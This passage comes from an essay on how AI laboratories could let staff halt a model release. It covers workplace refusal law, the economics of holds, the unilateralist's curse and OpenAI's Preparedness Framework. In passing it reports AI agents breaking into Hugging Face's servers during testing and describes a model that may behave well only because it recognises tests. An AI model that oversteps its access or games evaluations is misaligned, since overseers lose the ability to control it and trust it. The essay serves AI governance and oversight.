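The essay and its replies suggest some remedies. A company could give staff more of their pay in a form that keeps its value during a halt, or buy back shares they already hold. It could also warn them early that a pause is likely, offer them paid leave, and give everyone a "pause role", a project to join if their usual work stopped. A hold of a few days needs less than this, but the engineer would find it easier to ask for one if her colleagues had something else to do that week.

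Staff therefore have power as a group but little individually, and the group will often want to carry on. In an ordinary Canadian workplace, a union or the worker members of a committee can support a lone objector. Laboratories usually have neither, and no government inspector is on call to visit. If Quebec's experience is a guide, staff would mostly not use a right to object without such support.

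### Danger to other people

The deepest difference between a factory worker and an AI engineer who objects to a deployment seems to be that the engineer fears for strangers rather than for herself. Lawmakers have already addressed this difference in some other trades.

Section 100 of the Employment Rights Act 1996 gives employees in Great Britain a general protection when they act in "circumstances of danger which the employee reasonably believed to be serious and imminent". It is automatically unfair to dismiss an employee because they took, or proposed to take, "appropriate steps to protect himself or other persons from the danger". Section 44 gives matching protection against punishments short of dismissal.

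In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef refused to cook chicken that he thought was unfit for customers to eat. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "other persons" includes members of the public, not just fellow workers.

In *Oudahar v Esporta Group* (2011), another chef refused to mop a floor near exposed wires that his manager believed were safe. The same tribunal held that if the employee reasonably believed there was a danger, the employer's disagreement was irrelevant.

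The belief must be reasonable. In *Rodgers v Leeds Laser Cutting* (2022), the Court of Appeal ruled against a laser operator who stayed at home early in the COVID-19 pandemic. He usually shared a large workspace with only a few other people, and the original tribunal had not accepted that he reasonably believed there was a serious and imminent danger there.

American truck drivers have a narrower right under the Surface Transportation Assistance Act. The Act protects a driver who refuses to operate a vehicle because its hazardous condition gives him "a reasonable apprehension of serious injury to the employee or the public". A reasonable person in the same circumstances would have to see "a real danger of accident, injury, or serious impairment to health". As under the regulation in *Whirlpool*, the driver must have tried and failed to get the employer to fix the problem, but he does not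 have to show that there was too little time to call an inspector.

The leading dispute over the trucking law concerned what counts as a refusal. In January 2009, the brakes on Alphonse Maddin's trailer froze in Illinois, and the heater in his cab was broken. His employer, TransAm Trucking, told him to drag the trailer or stay put. He unhitched it and drove away to get warm, and TransAm fired him.

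In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling in Maddin's favour by two votes to one. The majority accepted the Labor Department's view that a driver "refuses to operate" a vehicle if he won't operate it as his employer orders. Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, dissented because Maddin had driven the truck, which Gorsuch thought was the opposite of refusing to operate it. The majority relied on a doctrine of deferring to government agencies that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, so another court might well agree with Gorsuch. Maddin feared mainly for himself, but the same provision covers a driver who fears for other motorists.

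The trucking law can't help the engineer. The British one might if she worked at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London, although it is hard to predict how a tribunal would treat an AI model. Her biggest problem would probably be showing that the danger was imminent. If she thinks a model could help someone build a weapon within a year or two, the danger is serious but hard to call imminent. She would have a better case if the release was tomorrow and the model had already broken into a stranger's servers during testing. A tribunal would judge her steps partly by the facilities and advice available to her at the time, so if the company had a working halt procedure, she would do well to use it before trying anything more drastic.

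These laws show that a right to refuse can cover danger to the public, but they don't stop the work itself. The restaurant could still have asked another chef to cook the chicken.

### The competition objection

If an engineer rightly objects that a model is unsafe and her company halts its deployment, rivals could still reach the same capability a few months later and perhaps release it with less care. The company would then have lost its lead without making the public safer.

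Laboratory leaders have made many of these points themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in September that the industry must slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of what the agents had done to Hugging Face. He thought that a race driven by commercial incentives could worsen the risks. He proposed three steps: admitting embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments. Anthropic took only the first step on its own. Amodei said parts of the second would be legally difficult without government support.

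The "Pacing the Frontier" letter had made a similar point on July 28, 2026. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi counted 1,224 signers from frontier laboratories. According to Nolan, they included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

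The letter also blamed "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses a game theory term for a situation in which everyone would be better off if they all cooperated, but each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. Everyone may be safer if all the laboratories slow down, but any laboratory that slows down alone risks losing to its competitors.

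Financial commitments make it harder for an AI laboratory to halt a deployment. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which run for years. They argue that investors who have bet this much on speed won't let the companies slow down. If capability researchers leave for rivals during a halt, as predicted in the essay on staff incentives, the halt could speed those rivals up.

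The argument usually ends with China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would accept no slowdown that let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, partly because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. Others doubt that even the American companies would cooperate. Noah Giansiracusa, a critic quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, said there was "zero chance there will be a slowdown" and expected Elon Musk to refuse.

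Some of the people who say they can't stop alone also have an interest in not stopping. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race while he called for everyone to slow down, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. That interest is a reason to check how much the argument covers, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

It covers much less than it seems to, because the letter and the essay are about the speed of the whole industry. The letter didn't ask any company to slow down at the time. Amodei said that pacing does not mean halting training, and he hoped it would buy "an extra year or two". The engineer is asking for a hold of perhaps a few days on one release, and her company doesn't need a treaty or an agreement with its rivals to do that. Alaga and Schuett warned in *Coordinated pausing* (2023) that developers who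 agree to pause together may break antitrust law, a problem that a hold by one company avoids.

A five-day hold is short compared with the usual time between releases. Robinson oversaw safety reports for 12 frontier launches in three and a half years at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* in The Indian Express. If those launches were evenly spread, they came about 15 weeks apart, and a five-day hold would have taken up about 5% of that time.

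Laboratories have also survived longer stops than this. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with US export controls, according to Nolan. Karpf still described the company as winning in mid-September, so the suspension clearly did not remove it from the frontier. This is only one case, however, and officials delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at around the same time, so not every rival was free to move ahead.

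OpenAI has also stopped work without waiting for its rivals. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios. A spokesperson told Robinson that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". OpenAI can therefore hardly claim that competition makes every hold impossible.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated November, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, and said it had often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. This is his account of his own company, but it suggests he thinks a laboratory can tolerate losing some ground.

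A simple inequality shows where the competition objection works and where it fails. A hold is worth its cost when

*p* × (1 − *r*) × *H* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the hold stops this company from causing a serious harm, *r* is the chance that a rival would cause the same harm anyway, *H* is the size of the harm, and *C* is the loss caused by the hold, including any lost lead.

Suppose a week's hold costs $100 million and the harm would be $200 billion, near the low end of the "hundreds of billions" that Amodei feared from a swarm of agents taking over the internet. Let *p* be the chance that the deployment would cause this harm without the hold. If no rival would cause the same harm, the hold is worth its cost when *p* is above 1 in 2,000. If there is a 90% chance that a rival would, *p* has to be above 1 in 200. Unless a rival is almost certain to cause the harm, the hold is worth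 its cost when *p* is high enough.

*r* depends on the kind of danger. If OpenAI had stopped its evaluations in May, another laboratory's agents would not necessarily have broken into Hugging Face instead, so *r* was low. It is also low for a faulty safeguard or a botched test, because these problems are specific to one company's product. For AI that speeds up its own development, *r* may be close to 1, because several laboratories are working on it at once. The competition objection is therefore strong when a lone company tries to hold back the whole field, but weak when an engineer has found something wrong with one model.

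A company can also reverse a hold, releasing the model the next week if the objection turns out to be mistaken. It cannot recall published weights, which is why Alaga and Schuett thought that developers in their scheme should not publish the weights of frontier models at all. They also relay advice that would reduce *C*, such as not promising release dates and having other projects ready to use the idle computers.

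This reply has limits. Any objection can pass the test if the imagined harm is large enough, and a company that held releases for every such fear would soon have the slowdown it was trying to avoid. A week's delay also sets a company back further when the field is moving faster, so if Amodei is right that AI is speeding up AI development, holds will set companies back more at about the time they are most needed. And a hold stays short only if somebody can answer the objector's question. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have done much with the extra time. The same is true of a hold if the question would take years of research to answer.

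### Who could judge

A mechanic can say whether brakes work, but it is less obvious who could say whether a model is safe to release, because the danger is a matter of probability and experts disagree about it. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at above 10%. He also said that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. The critics in Scientific American, however, doubted that AI would soon be improving itself.

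Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But Alaga and Schuett leave "sufficiently" undefined, and call defining it one of the hardest parts of their proposal. The threshold must be low enough to catch dangerous models without stopping harmless work.

In his resignation essay in *The Atlantic*, Robinson criticised OpenAI's habit of "iterative deployment", or releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. He wanted AI companies to learn from older industries and work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do", he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should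 run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026). He also thought a major loss of control over AI would do far more harm than a single nuclear meltdown.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. These measures don't quite answer Robinson's complaint about a culture that expects to fix problems as they arise, since better monitoring mainly helps a company fix them sooner.

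A laboratory could copy the nuclear industry's backup systems and slow planning without first settling what a model might do. The comparison with nuclear power is less useful for judging whether a system is safe. A nuclear inspector can rely on well-understood physics and decades of operating records, and a reactor does not behave better because it recognises an inspection. Robinson seems to accept this. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, the second of the two changes he called for was new science to ensure that more capable models make safe choices when nobody is looking. He wanted that science to come before companies build significantly more capable systems. Nobody could develop it during a hold of a few days, so in effect he was asking for a much longer pause.

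If a judge had to decide whether a model is safe in general, the fourth premise would fail, at least for now. Most objections probably won't require such a broad decision. If an OpenAI engineer had objected in May, a reviewer would have had to find out what the traffic was and whether the test environment was really cut off from the internet. Other objections might depend on whether the model that passed the tests is the one the company is about to release, or whether a safeguard still works after the last round of training. A competent person with access to the logs could often answer such questions within days.

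Competent people will sometimes still disagree when the evidence is complete. An inspection can't settle such a dispute the way a mechanic's check might settle one about a machine, so the procedure has to specify what happens to the release while nobody knows who is right.

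## What should be enough to trigger a halt, and who may trigger it

A hold has to begin before anyone knows whether the objection is right, so the company must decide in advance how much evidence the engineer needs to get one and whether she can start it alone. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) separates the authority to stop a system from the evidence that justifies stopping it, and thinks AI laws rarely settle either in enough detail. The EU AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a "stop" button or something similar, but leaves open most of the hard questions about who should press it and when.

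People may fail to press a stop button in an emergency, or they may press it needlessly. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button beside them. He died ten days later. Anyone can also press the button for no reason, and the sudden stop can injure riders. A laboratory faces the same trade-off, because making holds easier to start will let fewer faults through but produce more needless holds.

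### Five standards of belief

A company could let anyone halt a step they honestly believe is dangerous. It could require a reasonable belief, meaning one that a competent colleague with the same information might share. It could require a "substantial and specific danger", a phrase from American whistleblower law, or an imminent danger, as the offshore drilling rule does. Or it could ignore beliefs and halt only when a model crosses a measured threshold, such as a score on a test of whether it can help someone make a pathogen.

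A rule can set one standard for the belief, such as honesty or reasonableness, and another for the danger, such as "substantial and specific" or "imminent". According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, Illinois protects whistleblowers who believe in good faith that there is a substantial and specific danger, while federal employees must reasonably believe that there is one.

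Consider three objections to next week's release:

- **A failed test.** The model gave usable help with 8% of the dangerous requests in a safety test, and the company's limit is 5%.
- **Unease without a metric.** An experienced evaluator has read several hundred transcripts and suspects that the model behaves well only because it recognises the tests. She has no score to support this.
- **Less time for testing.** A tester complains that managers cut the testing from three weeks to five days.

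| Standard | Failed test | Unease without a metric | Less time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest belief | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| Reasonable belief | Hold | Hold if she can point to what worries her | Hold if the missing tests matter |
| Substantial and specific danger | Hold | Probably no hold | Probably no hold |
| Imminent danger | Hold only if harm would soon follow | No hold | No hold |
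| Measured threshold | Hold | No hold | No hold |

The stricter standards mostly catch the failed test, which is where the company least needs an objector, because the result is already on record.

A measured threshold works worst for complaints about too little testing time. A test that nobody ran can't produce a failing score, so a company that relies only on thresholds makes a halt less likely whenever it cuts testing. It can fix this fairly easily by treating a missing result as a failure.

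"Substantial and specific" is a hard standard to meet for AI. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the nature and timing of AI risks may be extremely difficult to determine in advance. The evaluator cannot name a specific harm, and neither could the OpenAI engineers who saw odd traffic in May.

A better test for a halt than imminent harm would be how soon the company will lose the ability to undo the step. Imminence makes sense for a valve that is about to burst, but if a company is publishing a model's weights, its last chance to prevent even a distant harm is on release day.

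Some advice on ordinary workplaces comes close to accepting honest belief alone. In Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority*, a specialist named Bertolet says that a worker's discomfort, for instance with heights, is a valid ground for stopping. If the employer investigates and finds the workplace safe, he suggests moving the worker to a more comfortable job. In SHRM's *Stopping Unsafe Work*, he says there should be "absolutely no retribution". Reassignment works for a fear of heights, but moving the evaluator to another project would not change the model.

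Reasonable belief therefore seems the best standard for starting a hold, provided that missing evidence counts as a reason. The evaluator would have to show a colleague the transcripts that worry her, but she wouldn't have to prove what the model will do. Her record should also count, because if three of the last ten models she worried about turned out to have a real fault, her unease is good evidence even without a metric. Honest belief can remain the standard for protecting her from punishment, and crossing a threshold can start a hold without anyone objecting.

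### How long a hold is worth

Reasonable belief is enough to start a hold, but it doesn't tell the company how long to wait. A simple rule is that a hold is worth its cost when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c* × *d*

Here *p* is the chance that the objection is right, and *r* is the chance that the review catches the fault and the company acts on it. (In the earlier inequality about competition, *r* was the chance that a rival would cause the same harm.) *L* is the loss avoided, *c* is the cost of each day of delay, and *d* is the number of days. If a rival would cause some of the loss anyway, *L* should exclude that part.

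Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 5%, *r* is 60%, *L* is $2 billion and *c* is $5 million a day. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.6 × $2 billion, or $60 million, which would cover the cost of a 12-day halt. If halting a more valuable release cost $100 million a week, the same benefit would cover about four days.

Beyond twelve days, the hold costs more than it saves, so the best length is usually shorter. With these numbers, each percentage point added to *r*, the chance of catching the fault, is worth $1 million, and another day of review is worthwhile only if it adds at least five points.

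The rule also means that the most worrying objection doesn't always justify the longest hold. Suppose the evaluator has a 5% chance of being right, but a review has only a 20% chance of confirming a suspicion as vague as hers. Her objection justifies a four-day hold. Suppose the complaint about testing time has only a 2% chance of being right, but running the missing tests would catch the fault 90% of the time. That complaint justifies a hold of about a week.

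The main weakness of the rule is that nobody knows *p*. Companies have few past cases to count, and a new model may fail in a new way. If reasonable people put *p* anywhere between 0.1% and 10%, the longest worthwhile hold is between six hours and 24 days. Reviewers can instead start with the length of a hold and calculate the *p* that would justify it. A three-day hold costs $15 million, so it is worthwhile if *p* is above 1.25%. The reviewers can then ask whether anyone can confidently put *p* below 1.25%, which is easier than agreeing on a number.

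The rule also handles irreversible harm badly. It treats a 5% chance of losing $2 billion the same as a certain loss of $100 million. That is reasonable when a company can pay for the damage and do better next time, but nobody can compensate the dead or recall published weights. A larger *L* would help, but people would disagree about how much larger. It may be better to use the rule only for steps the company can undo. Other steps could wait until the review has an answer or, failing that, until a fixed deadline, when someone else would decide.

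The company pays for the delay, but most of the loss may fall on people outside it. If the company expects to bear only a tenth of the $2 billion loss, the same calculation justifies a hold of little more than a day. A halt procedure should therefore define *L* to include everyone's losses.

### One signature or two

A company worried about needless holds might require two people to sign an objection. Suppose 500 employees can start a hold, and each raises a false alarm on 0.2% of releases. The chance that a release gets at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.998^500, or about 63%. The chance of at least two is about 26%, so requiring a second signature would prevent more than half of the needless holds.

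But a two-signature rule also prevents useful halts. Suppose five people see a real fault and each has an independent 30% chance of speaking up. There is an 83% chance that at least one will speak up, but only a 47% chance that at least two will. If only one person has seen the fault, a strict two-signature rule prevents a halt unless she persuades someone else to sign.

These figures are also illustrations, and the two kinds of error don't cost the same. If investigators take three days to dismiss a false alarm, requiring a second signature saves about $5.5 million per release in needless delay. When a release does have a $2 billion fault, the requirement lowers the chance of an objection by 36 percentage points, for an expected cost of about $430 million if a review would have caught the fault 60% of the time. One signature is then the better rule if more than about 1 release in 80 has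 such a fault. If investigators can dismiss a false alarm in a day, that threshold falls to about 1 in 235.

The calculations assume that people decide independently, which they often don't. If all five witnesses follow the same senior colleague, they will all speak up or all stay silent, and either rule will catch the fault only 30% of the time. False alarms can also cluster, for instance after a frightening news story.

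People may also be less likely to act when they think somebody else will. Safety+Health mentions this "bystander" effect as a reason workers say nothing about unsafe acts. If ten people see a fault and each independently has a 10% chance of speaking up, the chance that somebody objects is 65%, compared with 83% for five people at 30% each. A company could give named people the job of objecting if they see a fault, so they can't assume it is someone else's responsibility.

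Requiring a second signature would be less of a barrier if people were more willing to sign. If each of the five witnesses had a 50% chance of speaking up, a two-signature rule would catch the fault 81% of the time, about as often as a one-signature rule would if each had a 30% chance. But an engineer looking for a co-signer has to approach colleagues who may lose money from the delay, and she may have to reveal her doubts before she has any protection.

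It therefore seems best to let one person start a short hold, and to get a second opinion before deciding whether to extend it. Contractors and outside testers who work on the model should also be able to start one. LawAI makes a similar point about whistleblower law, reasoning that outside testers are well placed to notice new risks.

### The unilateralist's curse

The 63% figure is an example of a more general problem, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine a group of people who all want to do what is best for everyone and can each undertake an initiative alone, such as publishing research on a dangerous virus. Each person estimates the initiative's value with some random error. Even if the true value is negative, the initiative goes ahead whenever the most optimistic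 person thinks it is positive.

If each of *N* people has an independent chance *p* of making this mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In one of their examples, the initiative is bad enough that each person would wrongly favour it about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50%, even if nobody is selfish or biased.

The same problem arises in reverse when any one person can block an initiative, as any permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. If each of 500 employees could block a release, the most pessimistic employee would decide, and the company would hold back too many good models even if its staff were right on average.

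Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people facing the unilateralist's curse can share what they know, hold a majority vote or defer to an institution that decides for them all. They can also allow for the curse in their own judgement. An engineer who alone wants to stop a release would ask why no one else does. If 50 equally informed colleagues have considered the same evidence and disagree, she has a good reason to doubt herself. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, an online essay, argues that the curse does not affect every kind of agent.

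But this correction only works if her colleagues have formed a view. If she is the only person who has read the logs, she can infer almost nothing from their silence. A majority vote has the same weakness, because most of the 500 voters would know nothing about the fault.

A short hold avoids most of the unilateralist's curse because a group, not the employee who starts the hold, decides whether the model is released. This is roughly what Bostrom and colleagues recommend. They also say that the curse is milder when people can undo an action, and a company can lift a hold on any day. The curse is therefore a good argument against giving every employee a permanent veto, but a weak one against letting each of them start a hold.

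The unilateralist's curse also applies to the companies themselves. If several laboratories could release a similar dangerous model, the one that most underestimates the danger will tend to release it first. This makes releases too common across the industry, and holds inside each company would make them less common.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle could make things worse in a group that already discourages people from acting alone. They also admit that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in the past, and give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. But they suggest that the successes may be easier to remember. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another online essay, uses their admission about the past to argue against them. For a laboratory, what matters is whether its staff are more likely to object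 too often or to stay silent, and studies of other industries mostly suggest silence.

### Why workers don't use the power to stop

On August 6, 2012, a pipe was leaking at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. Chevron's policy gave every worker the authority to stop unsafe work. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Investigation Report* (2015), some of the people removing insulation from the pipe were uncomfortable with the job, and some recommended shutting the unit down, but none of them formally used this authority. The unit kept running, and the pipe ruptured, causing a fire.

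One employee told investigators that after giving his opinion, "I walked away because I let the head operator handle the decisions". Another had suggested stopping to reconsider, but managers told him it was an emergency. He gave up because everyone else seemed to agree and he didn't want "any flack for stopping the job myself". The U.S. Chemical Safety Board lists similar reasons why stop-work programmes fail. Workers think the decision belongs to someone more senior, don't want to delay the job, and fear reprisals.

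Workers at the same refinery had successfully used their stop-work authority against simpler hazards, such as missing protective equipment or a skipped step. They found it harder to use when the danger was uncertain and a stop meant shutting down a whole unit. Objecting to a model release is much more like shutting down a unit over a leaking pipe than stopping a job over missing equipment.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites a survey of 2,600 workers, mostly in oil and gas services, who intervened in only 39% of the unsafe acts they saw. Ragain, Ragain and colleagues (2011), in *Study*, report that workers often held back because they doubted that they could intervene effectively, and also worried about making the other person angry or defensive. If each of five witnesses had a 39% chance of speaking up, they would catch a fault 92% of the time when a halt required one signature and 65%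 of the time when it required two. But a fault in a model is probably harder to recognise than an unsafe act on a drilling site, so even the 30% chance of speaking up in the earlier example may be optimistic for a laboratory.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's main remedy is for refineries to decide in advance which kinds of leak require a shutdown. Workers then depend less on individual courage, because they only have to check whether a leak meets the criteria. Chevron adopted a protocol of this kind after the fire. This remedy supports automatically holding an AI deployment when a test fails or is missing. But the board also recommended that California let individual refinery workers stop work they perceive as unsafe until the employer resolves the matter or a regulator intervenes.

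*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) gives a reason to be cautious about written criteria. During three months of fieldwork at a water company, one researcher rode along with six repair crews, who were supposed to cancel a job if they couldn't meet the requirements on their safety checklists. The researcher saw this kind of requirement stop a job only once, when a repair turned out to be inside a rail corridor and needed a railway observer. Nearly every crew said that some checklist items were impossible to meet, but they carried on because the next crew would face the same problem.

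But the crews often stopped work for other reasons. Workers operating alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs, usually because another crew had better tools or more people. They didn't have to justify handing work over and didn't think of it as a safety decision. Havinga and colleagues conclude that companies should make stopping routine and offer workers another way to get the job done.

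Handing over a leaking water meter costs far less than delaying a model, and six crews at one company are a small sample. But the finding fits with *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018), a study based on ten focus groups in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. It found that whether people stopped work depended on the social and technical setting as well as their own willingness.

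This also casts doubt on assertiveness training. Hastings-Woodhouse presents such training for junior aircrew as a model for an AI project. Havinga and colleagues say that some programmes made people more willing to challenge superiors during exercises, but that research has not shown that the wider training programme improves safety in aviation or elsewhere.

A laboratory could try to make holds as ordinary as the water company's handovers. The engineer might say that a test needs two more days and a biologist, without having to declare the whole release unsafe. The laboratory would need to keep a biologist available, or the engineer's request would stop the work and nobody could finish it. Small holds like this would also give managers and staff practice before a serious one.

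### Sabotage and bad faith

Making a hold easier to start also makes it easier to abuse. A rival or a foreign government could recruit an employee to delay a model. An employee might also use a hold to settle a grudge, win a staffing dispute or block a contract she opposes on moral grounds.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes seriously the risk of sabotage "under the guise of safety concern". In her main proposal for a government AI project, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once, but a longer pause would need senior approval. In an alternative she describes, staff could only request a pause, and internal compliance or risk monitoring teams would have to review the request within a short period.

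She thinks the choice depends on how quickly a dangerous model could get out of control. If a system might improve itself drastically within hours or minutes, which she calls speculative but hard to rule out, a review could come too late. The most cautious policy would therefore give everyone on the project the authority to halt it immediately, though this would carry some risk of sabotage.

A laboratory can use different rules for different steps. If agents in a test are breaking into another company's servers, they can keep doing damage during a review, so one person should be able to stop the test immediately. If the release is a week away, a reviewer can take a day to consider a request without exposing any customer to the model. Managers might leave the request unanswered until release day, but the laboratory could prevent this by turning any request that nobody answers within 24 hours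 into a hold.

Limiting how long one person can halt a release alone also reduces the damage a saboteur can do. At $5 million a day, a one-hour halt costs the company about $200,000, compared with $60 million for a 12-day hold. A saboteur could object again the next day, so the company would need to require new evidence for a second hold on the same step. That requirement should not apply when a different person raises the same fault, since this may be a sign that the first objector was right.

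A hold is also a poor tool for sabotage, because the people running the procedure have the objector's name on record and reason to examine her motives and evidence. Someone with enough access to object credibly could probably do more harm by quietly corrupting data or stealing the weights. Canada's experience shows little sign of widespread bad faith either, although a foreign intelligence service would have less reason to recruit a baggage handler than an AI researcher.

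Investigators should therefore check the claim before considering the objector's motives. If a saboteur reports that the test environment is connected to the internet, someone still needs to check the connection. The objector's motives matter more when the claim is hard to check, as with the evaluator's unease, and when the company has to decide whether to trust the objector with another hold. A mistaken objection alone should not count as evidence of bad faith. With the 5% chance used above, a hold can be well justified even though 19 out of 20 such objections turn out to be wrong.

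## The first stage: a hold and an internal investigation

Suppose the engineer reports on Monday that the model due for release on Friday may not be the one that passed the safety tests, because a colleague retrained part of it over the weekend. Somebody with access to the files could probably settle this in a day or two. The first stage has to hold the release, preserve the files, and assign the check to someone other than the person who wants to ship.

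### What the first few days need

The engineer needs one place to send her objection and a short form on which to state which step worries her, what she saw, what could go wrong, and when the company will no longer be able to undo the step. Whoever receives the form should log the time and reply at once. If she tells her manager instead, he should have to pass the objection on the same day. Otherwise he could decide whether the company counts it as received.

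The hold should start immediately and cover as little as possible. Here it would cover the release of this version, including any early release to selected customers, while work on other models continues. When nobody yet knows how far a problem reaches, it is safer to stop too much and narrow the hold later. OpenAI did this after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first paused frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume.

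Someone also has to protect the evidence in the first hours. An investigator would want the exact version of the model, the test settings and results, the logs, and the messages about the retraining. An engineer who repairs a faulty test environment on Monday afternoon may accidentally erase the only record of how long it had been faulty. Unless harm is still going on, somebody should copy the evidence before anyone makes repairs.

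Canadian employers investigate refusals themselves, and a laboratory would have to do the same at this stage because few outsiders have the necessary access. But the investigator shouldn't report to the head of the release or earn a bonus that depends on the release. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for this kind of independence in the person who challenges a decision, and it matters at least as much in the person who judges the challenge. Complete neutrality is impossible where most staff hold shares. The people who understand the model best will often be on the release team, so the investigator should interview them but not let them write the report.

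The Canada Labour Code sets no limit in hours or days for its internal stages, but a laboratory should set one. Three working days, with one written extension, would suit a question like the engineer's. If the deadline passes without an answer, the hold should stay in place and the case should go to the review committee. If the hold lapsed instead, managers could defeat an objection by ignoring it.

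The engineer should then get a written answer in which the investigator explains what he checked, what he found and what he couldn't establish. She should see a draft first and be able to correct it, since she may be the only person who would notice if he had looked at the wrong log. Rosenbacke and colleagues would defend a manager whose reasonable decision turned out badly, but not one who ignored a warning without giving a written reason.

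### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's main rules are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still described in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework deals with "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. When a model reaches the High threshold for one of these, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have them during development.

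Before a release, staff send their test results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, and it can ask for more tests. It then makes a recommendation to the chief executive or his designee, who makes the decision. The chief executive or his designee also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse the decision.

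Under this framework, an engineer at OpenAI can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. She can also report a possible violation of the framework or a problem with how the company is applying it, and OpenAI promises to track such reports and investigate them appropriately. *OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes an anonymous line and a ban on retaliation. The compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of legal or policy violations. It helps that these teams are outside the release team, but most of them would need technical help to judge whether a safeguard still works after retraining.

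The framework does not put the release on hold during the investigation, set a deadline or promise the engineer a written answer. It mainly invites reports that somebody has broken or misapplied its rules. If everyone has followed the rules and she still thinks the model is dangerous, she has to rely on the general policy, which covers AI safety concerns.

She may also find that OpenAI's requirements have changed. OpenAI may adjust them if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the other developer.

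If a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, the framework lets the company ask the Safety Advisory Group to process a report urgently. It is unclear whether an ordinary employee can make that request. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI also gave safety drills a lower priority, in favour of continuously attacking its own models to find weaknesses. That may be a better way to test a model, but it doesn't show whether the company's people can carry out a stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested it.

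### A halt that a capability sets off

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development when a model reaches a Critical threshold, until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that specification itself, which weakens the requirement.

OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but it seems not to have done so. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It formally placed Astra at the Critical level on September 1, in *Path to Astra*. Between those dates, it continued Astra training and testing that met its new security requirements, but kept a significant number of other workloads paused until staff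 could move them to safer environments. Whether this partial pause satisfied the halt clause depends on whether those requirements amounted to a Critical standard, which OpenAI judged for itself.

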